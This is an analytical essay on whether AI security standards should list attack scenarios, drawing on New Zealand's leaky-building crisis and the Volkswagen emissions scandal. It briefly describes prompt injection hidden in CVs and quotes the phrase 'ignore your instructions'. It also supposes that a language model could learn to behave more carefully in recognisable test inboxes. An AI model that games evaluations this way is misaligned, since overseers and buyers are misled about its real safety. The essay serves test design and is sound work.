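If a standard prescribed attack scenarios, the committee that writes the standard would choose the attacks instead of the company. Regulators of car emissions and buildings have been deciding how much to prescribe for much longer, but applying their experience to AI security takes some inference.

For AI, Bezombes and colleagues come close to opposing prescribed attack scenarios. They argue that security requirements should be based on an analysis of the particular system, because the attacks it must resist depend largely on what it does. That is a good reason not to write a single list of attacks for all AI systems, but it leaves open whether a list could work for one kind of product.

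### Comparable results

Suppose two companies sell e-mail assistants. One reports that 2% of attacks succeeded and the other reports 8%. If each company chose its own attacks, a buyer can't tell whether the first assistant is safer or its maker tested it less thoroughly. A common list of attacks would remove that doubt. Bezombes and colleagues describe the same problem in research, where results often can't be compared and it isn't always clear what works under what conditions. Hallensleben promotes quality measures for particular uses partly so that buyers can tell which AI product is better in a given scenario.

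But a common list can rank products in the wrong order. Suppose the first assistant fails on 1 of 50 listed attacks and 20 of 50 new ones, while the second fails on 4 listed attacks and 5 new ones. The list ranks the first assistant higher, although new attacks mislead it four times as often. This could happen because the first company trained its model on the list. It could also happen by accident, because how hard a fixed set of attacks is for a given model depends on which models the attackers practised against.

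A standard can make results comparable without listing attacks. It could prescribe a search procedure, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers, so that testers find new inputs for every product in the same way. However, Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that white-box attacks can give a false sense of security if testers don't tailor them to the model. A standard could also prescribe only what a test report must contain, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the conditions. A buyer could then see that one company allowed a single attempt per attack and another allowed a hundred. The need for comparison is therefore a stronger argument for common methods than for a common list of inputs.

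### A guaranteed minimum

A company without security specialists may not know which attacks to test. Suppose a small firm builds a CV-screening tool on a model it bought from a supplier. It types "ignore your instructions" into one CV, sees the tool rank the applicant normally and concludes that the tool resists prompt injection. If a standard listed white text, document metadata and words inside images as places to hide instructions, the firm would have to run three more tests, any of which might reveal a serious flaw. The assessor may not know more than the firm. Bezombes and colleagues found in 2023 that no standards covered the skills and tools of the people who carry out conformity assessments.

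The usual reply is that companies will treat a minimum as a target. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese describes this as "teaching to the test", where firms find ways to pass that suit their own interests and may neglect the purpose of the rule. He is writing about performance standards, but the problem can arise wherever companies know the test in advance. A company with €20,000 for security testing might spend all of it on the listed attacks, even if its engineers are more worried about something else.

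A prescribed list of attack scenarios may help companies that would otherwise have tested almost nothing, but it may distract those that would have tested well. Which effect is larger depends on how many companies are in each group, and there seem to be no reliable figures for that.

### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand's experience with building rules is the best-known warning about relying on assessors' judgement. Its rules prescribed how to build until the early 1990s, when they were replaced by a performance-based code that instead stated what a building had to achieve. The code took effect in January 1993. In excerpts published by Laxon, the official investigator Don Hunn wrote that the reform was meant to simplify over-complicated rules and reduce the industry's costs.

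*Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) describes two ways builders could comply with the building code. They could follow an "acceptable solution", one of the old prescriptive standards, which automatically counted as compliance. Or they could propose an "alternative solution", and the local authority had to decide whether it met the code's requirements, which were sometimes quite general.

Houses in a Mediterranean style became popular from the mid-1990s. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how they leaked. They had no eaves, and builders commonly fixed the outer cladding to the frame without leaving a cavity for drainage. Wind drove rain into cracks and joints, and the water couldn't get out. The timber inside, which from 1995 was often untreated, then rotted. Estimates of the number of defective homes built between 1992 and 2008 range from 22,000 to 89,000. For a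 middle estimate of 42,000, the repair cost was NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars.

Mumford argues that the people who had to judge unfamiliar designs lacked the expertise. There was apparently no formal risk assessment of the new cladding, and information about its performance reached the authorities too slowly. This supports a prescribed minimum. An assessor who can't invent attacks on an AI system can still run those on a list, just as one who can't judge a new type of wall can still check whether the builder has left a drainage cavity.

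But New Zealand's code did include prescriptive solutions, and they were little help with the new designs. According to an opinion article in Building Today, a trade magazine, the original solution for exterior cladding gave only nominal coverage to three types of wall and no effective coverage to windows. The article also claims that no leaky building complied with the code, and Mumford agrees about buildings damaged by leaks. The required result was therefore reasonable, but authorities approved buildings that didn't achieve it. An assessor under clause B could make the same mistake by approving a car after a weak search for harmful stickers.

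*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) disputes that the crisis discredits performance-based regulation. It describes a series of separate changes in design and materials that each removed some of a house's protection against water. Nobody had imagined their combined effect. The industry had also forgotten earlier cladding failures and knew little about similar problems overseas.

Zuccollo and Hensen also rely on Layton's point that the repair bill is not the net cost of changing the rules. Building prices roughly doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the bill comes to about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. After further adjustments, Layton puts the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion. The new rules would have paid for themselves if they had raised the industry's productivity by 1.8% a year, though the calculation doesn't establish that they did.

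Layton notes that Britain, Japan and Australia made similar reforms at around the same time, which suggests that a performance-based code needn't end in a crisis. But Mumford, citing a 2003 study by Peter May, calls New Zealand's code uniquely pure and says other countries kept quite prescriptive rules. If that difference explains New Zealand's crisis, it favours a mixture of performance-based and prescriptive rules.

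New Zealand replaced the system in 2004. Mumford's thesis, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes the new system as still performance-based but more conservative. Layton adds that the local authorities that approve buildings must now be accredited by a body that examines their technical competence, resources and procedures. Accreditation addresses the lack of expertise directly, and a regulator could require it of AI assessors whether or not the standard lists attacks.

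AI security differs from leaky buildings in two important ways. Attackers, unlike rain, adapt to a product's design and look for whatever weakness it has. New Zealand could also fall back on building methods refined over many years of trial and error, while AI security has no comparable stock of proven methods. Bezombes and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an active area of research and expect early standards on robustness to need regular updates. A committee that listed attacks today would therefore be much less sure of its list than New Zealand's builders were of their drainage cavities.

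### New attacks and slow revisions

Suppose a committee publishes a list in 2027 that covers 80% of the attacks people actually use, and attackers replace a fifth of their remaining 2027 methods each year. By the time the committee revises the list in 2030, the old version will cover only about 41% of attacks (0.8 × 0.8³). These figures are invented, but attacks on AI can change faster than standards. DiffSign fooled commercial cars within about a year of tests in which most printed patterns had failed, while prEN 18282 is due for publication eight months after its committee issued the draft for comment, even under a procedure meant to save time.

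Zuccollo and Hensen argue that prescriptive rules in general can fail when the assumptions behind them change or turn out to be incomplete. In AI security, a new research paper could be enough to cause that.

Supporters of a list can answer that old attacks don't stop working when new ones appear. A shopper can still print a patch published years ago, and white text can still mislead a badly built assistant. A product that fails an old test has a real weakness, so a good product will rarely fail an outdated list. An outdated list becomes harmful when customers treat a pass as evidence that the product resists attacks nobody tested.

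A performance-based standard needs fewer amendments, but somebody still has to follow the research. If an assessor under clause B has read nothing since 2027, their tests in 2030 will be as outdated as an old list of attacks. The gap will also be harder for others to notice than one in a published list, which anyone can read.

More general wording also lasts longer. A requirement that covers "the four sticker patterns in the annex" can be out of date within a month. "Any sticker that leaves the sign legible" includes patterns nobody has designed yet but excludes projected light. "Any change to the sign or to the light falling on it" includes infrared lamps too. However, each broader version leaves the assessor with more to decide and a wider range of attacks to search.

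### Volkswagen and the fixed test

American law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, and the authorities measured emissions in a laboratory. Volkswagen programmed its engines to detect the laboratory equipment and pollute less during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Some of the engines couldn't meet the limit without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The deception lasted nearly seven years. It was discovered because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

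Makers of heavy truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. Their engines had to meet an emissions limit averaged over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines met it, but after a while on the open road their computers switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides.

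The truck-engine makers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" and settled out of court. The Independent Institute, a critic of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argues that the engines met the agency's test exactly. It says the EPA had approved the electronic controls and that the test simulated only urban driving. If that is right, the truck case shows better than Volkswagen's how far a company can depart from a rule's purpose while satisfying its wording.

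Coglianese and Nash treat both cases as failures of performance-based regulation, because the rules set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. They blame inadequate tests and insufficiently vigilant regulators. Their 2017 article, *The Law of the Test*, describes the required outcome as passing a test. Such regulation is closer to clause A in the stop-sign example than to clause B, since clause A fixes the tests but leaves the design free. The two scandals are therefore evidence against predictable tests, and they count against a prescribed list of attacks at least as much as against a required result.

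They are not evidence that clause B would work better. Clause B lets the manufacturer choose the tests, and a company willing to cheat in the government's laboratory is unlikely to have chosen a harder test for itself. The law also expressly banned defeat devices, so more careful drafting would probably not have stopped Volkswagen. An outsider exposed the deception by testing the cars in conditions the company hadn't prepared for.

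After the truck-engine case, regulators kept the fixed test and added others. The California Air Resources Board records that the fixed test had not controlled emissions in all kinds of driving, and that most of the manufacturers in the settlement agreed to meet supplementary tests by October 2002. One of these, the Not-To-Exceed test, covers a broad range of speeds and loads under conditions reasonably expected in normal use, according to J. J. Keller's *Not-To-Exceed test procedures* (2025). EPA's *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) went further and required manufacturers to use portable equipment to measure emissions from vehicles in use. These measures applied to heavy-duty engines, not to cars like Volkswagen's.

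AI regulators could copy only part of this remedy. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a car's exhaust in ordinary traffic, but nobody can see how the car responds to an adversarial sticker until someone applies one, so the authority would have to stage attacks. It could at least run them on products bought from ordinary shops, so that a company couldn't submit a specially prepared version.

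### Fitting a system to a test without cheating

A company can design for a test without trying to deceive anybody. Coglianese describes how early American air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average adult man. The air bags did, but they also killed children and smaller adults in accidents that would otherwise have been minor. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. An AI developer who trains a model on a public list of prompt injections can make the same mistake.

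Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the laboratory, but a language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. A simulated inbox may contain a few tidy messages from companies with invented names. If training rewards the model for resisting injections in such inboxes, it may learn to be careful when it sees these signs and less careful in a real inbox.

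A tester can look for this by running the same attacks in the simulated inbox and in a copy of a real one. If the attacks succeed in 1 of 200 runs in the simulation and 20 of 200 in the copy, the simulation's low rate is misleading. Something other than test recognition might explain the gap, such as the length of the real inbox, but the company would still have to use the higher rate. Prescribing a single test environment in a standard makes results easier to compare, but it risks the same misleading results because every developer and every model can become familiar with that environment.

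### Cost and fit

A prescribed test is usually cheaper for each company. At five minutes each, clause A's 240 presentations take 20 hours. Clause C, which requires five independent teams to search for harmful stickers, takes about 540 hours. If testing costs €100 an hour, clause A costs €2,000 and clause C about €54,000. A prescribed test also saves companies the cost of designing their own. If 200 companies each spent €50,000 working out which attacks to run, they would spend €10 million in total, much of it duplicating work that a committee could do once.

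These savings depend on the products being alike. Face-recognition gates at different borders face much the same attacks, so a shared list of attacks using masks, photographs and screens makes sense. But the AI Act's high-risk systems also include hiring tools, and most tests on a list covering all of these systems wouldn't apply to a given product. If only 5 of 20 listed scenarios apply to a CV-screening tool, its maker has to explain why it skipped the other 15 and may still not have tested for the attack that matters most.

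Bezombes and colleagues recommend general standards that apply across sectors, with more specific ones built on them where necessary. A general standard such as prEN 18282 could then specify how to choose and report attacks, and a standard for face-recognition gates could list some of them. However, there would be more standards to write and revise, and products that no sector standard covers would have only the general rules.

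Coglianese's "tunnel vision" is a problem whether a standard lists attacks or sets a maximum failure rate. American regulators once required medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them either, so some left their aspirin bottles open, which made it easier for children to poison themselves. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. Security tests can have similar effects. For example, training a classifier to resist small changes to pictures made it much worse at recognising foggy ones. Either kind of standard should therefore also set a minimum for ordinary performance.

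### Legal certainty

A list lets a company know when it has finished, because a sticker pattern discovered later can undo compliance with clause B but not with clause A, which contains the list. Mumford notes that certainty reduces the cost and risk of complying, and that people often say small and medium-sized firms especially need it. Regulators also value certainty because they know what to enforce.

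Flexible rules don't necessarily lead to fewer disputes either. Coglianese points out that businesses and environmental groups have filed many lawsuits against the EPA over its performance standards for emissions.

However, a standard that gives the manufacturer certainty can mislead the customer. Zuccollo and Hensen report that New Zealand home buyers generally thought the local authority was certifying their house as weathertight, and didn't allow for the risk of leaks. A buyer who sees that a camera "meets the standard for resistance to attack" may similarly not realise that the assessor tried only four stickers. The standard could require the certificate to list the attacks and the number of attempts, but many buyers wouldn't know how to interpret that.

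A list also doesn't determine who is responsible for the attacks it leaves out. Layton cites a 2009 government review in New Zealand, which found that many designers thought builders were responsible for meeting the building code, while builders thought the approving authority was. An AI product may involve a model supplier, a company that builds the product and an assessor, and each could assume that another has looked for unlisted attacks. The committee can prevent this by stating that the company that sells the product remains responsible for unlisted attacks. But then passing the listed tests no longer gives that company complete certainty, which was the main legal attraction of the list.

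### Does a public list help attackers?

Attackers might get ideas from a standard that lists attack scenarios. This seems a minor concern for most attacks, because researchers have already published thousands of papers about them, and attackers would learn nothing new from an entry such as "stickers on road signs". The concern is more serious if the list includes the exact patterns, because attackers could copy them with little effort.

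A list also reveals what assessors did not test. If every certified sign reader has passed tests with stickers but none has been tested with an infrared lamp, an attacker knows that the lamp is more likely to work. Carmakers can use the same list to find and fix the gap, but they may need months to update their vehicles, while an attacker can buy a lamp the same day.

Keeping the whole list secret would be worse, because companies couldn't prepare for the attacks, outsiders couldn't criticise the selection, and attackers would find many of the weaknesses anyway. A committee can reduce the risk by publishing the types of attack and the testing method while giving the actual patterns only to laboratories. This judgement is based on incentives rather than measured effects, and it would be different for a weakness that no company could yet fix.

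### A short list plus an open search

The Mercatus Center favours performance standards over design standards, but says few regulations are strictly one or the other. Security standards can also be mixed. The simplest mixture requires the assessor to test every product against a short list of attacks and then spend a fixed amount of time looking for others.

For a system that reads road signs, the assessor might spend three days on the listed attacks (stickers, projected light and fake signs) and another five on anything else that fits the threat model. The list guards against a lazy or inexperienced assessor, and the open search makes it risky for a company to prepare only for the listed attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend this kind of minimum for cars. They would have auditors check every production model for known backdoors but make tests for model theft optional.

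Both parts must be compulsory. New Zealand's builders could follow a prescriptive "acceptable solution" or use a design of their own, so the prescriptive part was optional. The American truck-engine rules are a better model, because engines had to pass the fixed test and stay within limits across a broad range of conditions.

The open search is expensive and makes results less comparable. A skilled assessor may find a flaw in five days that another would have missed, so the better laboratory fails more products and may lose customers to the worse one. Accrediting laboratories would help, as would a rule that a regulator, not the manufacturer, chooses the laboratory. The standard also has to define which discoveries count. If an assessor makes a car miss a sign by completely covering the sign, the manufacturer should be able to object that the attack falls outside the threat model.

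### A catalogue revised separately

A committee can put the list of attack scenarios in a separate catalogue that a smaller group updates every few months. The standard would then require only that companies test against the current catalogue. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, the group could add it without revising the standard. ETSI's report on testing techniques and the MITRE ATLAS knowledge base already contain much of the material, though neither is written as a set of compulsory tests.

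Frequent changes to the catalogue reduce legal certainty. Suppose a company submits its product in March, the group adds an attack in April, and the product fails against it in May. To avoid this, the standard needs a transition period, perhaps six months, during which the old catalogue still applies. Attackers can use the new attack throughout that period. Results from different years also stop being comparable, because a score of 95% on the 2027 catalogue may be worse than 90% on a harder one from 2028.

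For a harmonised standard, it also matters who controls the catalogue. If a small group can add or remove attacks, it can change what a company must do to earn the presumption of conformity, possibly without the scrutiny that the standard itself received. Requiring the Commission to approve each update would restore that scrutiny but bring back much of the delay.

### Undisclosed and randomised tests

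An assessor can expose a system that someone has fitted to a public list by using attacks that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. The number needed is surprisingly small. Suppose a developer has trained its model so that attacks from the public list succeed only 1% of the time, but new attacks still succeed 25% of the time. If the assessor tries 30 new attacks and the results are independent, seven or eight should succeed, and the chance that none does is less than 1 in 5,000. (Confirming that a success rate is really as low as 1% takes hundreds of trials, as calculated earlier.)

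If tests are undisclosed, a company that fails may not be able to find out why, and the assessor can't fully explain the result without revealing the attacks. The attacks also become less useful as laboratories reuse them, because developers learn about them from reports, former employees or their own logs. Laboratories then have to pay for new ones.

Randomised tests avoid some of this. The standard specifies the range of possible tests, such as distances from 10 to 40 metres, any time of day and any sticker that a stated search procedure produces. The assessor draws the actual tests at random and discloses them afterwards. The company knows the rules in advance and can check the result, but it can't prepare for the specific tests drawn. The tests still can't cover anything outside the specified range, so an infrared lamp would be missing if the committee hadn't thought of it.

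The standard must also limit repeat attempts. If a poor product has a 5% chance of passing a random test, a company that submits it ten times has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The standard could require companies to report every failed submission and to change the product before trying again.

Neither design would necessarily have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected the laboratory equipment and might have switched to the same low-pollution setting even if the test speeds were random. A test has to be both unpredictable and similar to ordinary use, which means realistic inboxes for an e-mail assistant and real roads for a car.

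### Test depth set by attack potential

A standard can also require more testing where a failure could do more harm. An office tool that sorts photographs might only have to withstand attacks that take a beginner a day, while a border gate would have to withstand an expert with special equipment and several months. The Common Criteria scoring system, which ISO/IEC 25959 is adapting for deep learning, works this way. It controls costs across very different products better than a common list can, because the maker of the photograph tool doesn't pay for tests that only a border gate needs. It also gives assessors a reason to leave out attacks that take more effort than the certificate covers.

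People can disagree about the scores, as the checkout example showed, and an attack's score falls as soon as somebody publishes a tool that makes the attack easy. A certificate issued in January for resistance to basic attackers may be wrong by March, so the scheme has to pay someone to rescore old attacks and decide what happens to products already on sale. The scores limit how hard the imagined attacker works but don't identify which attacks to try, so the assessor still needs a list, a search procedure or enough expertise to think of them.
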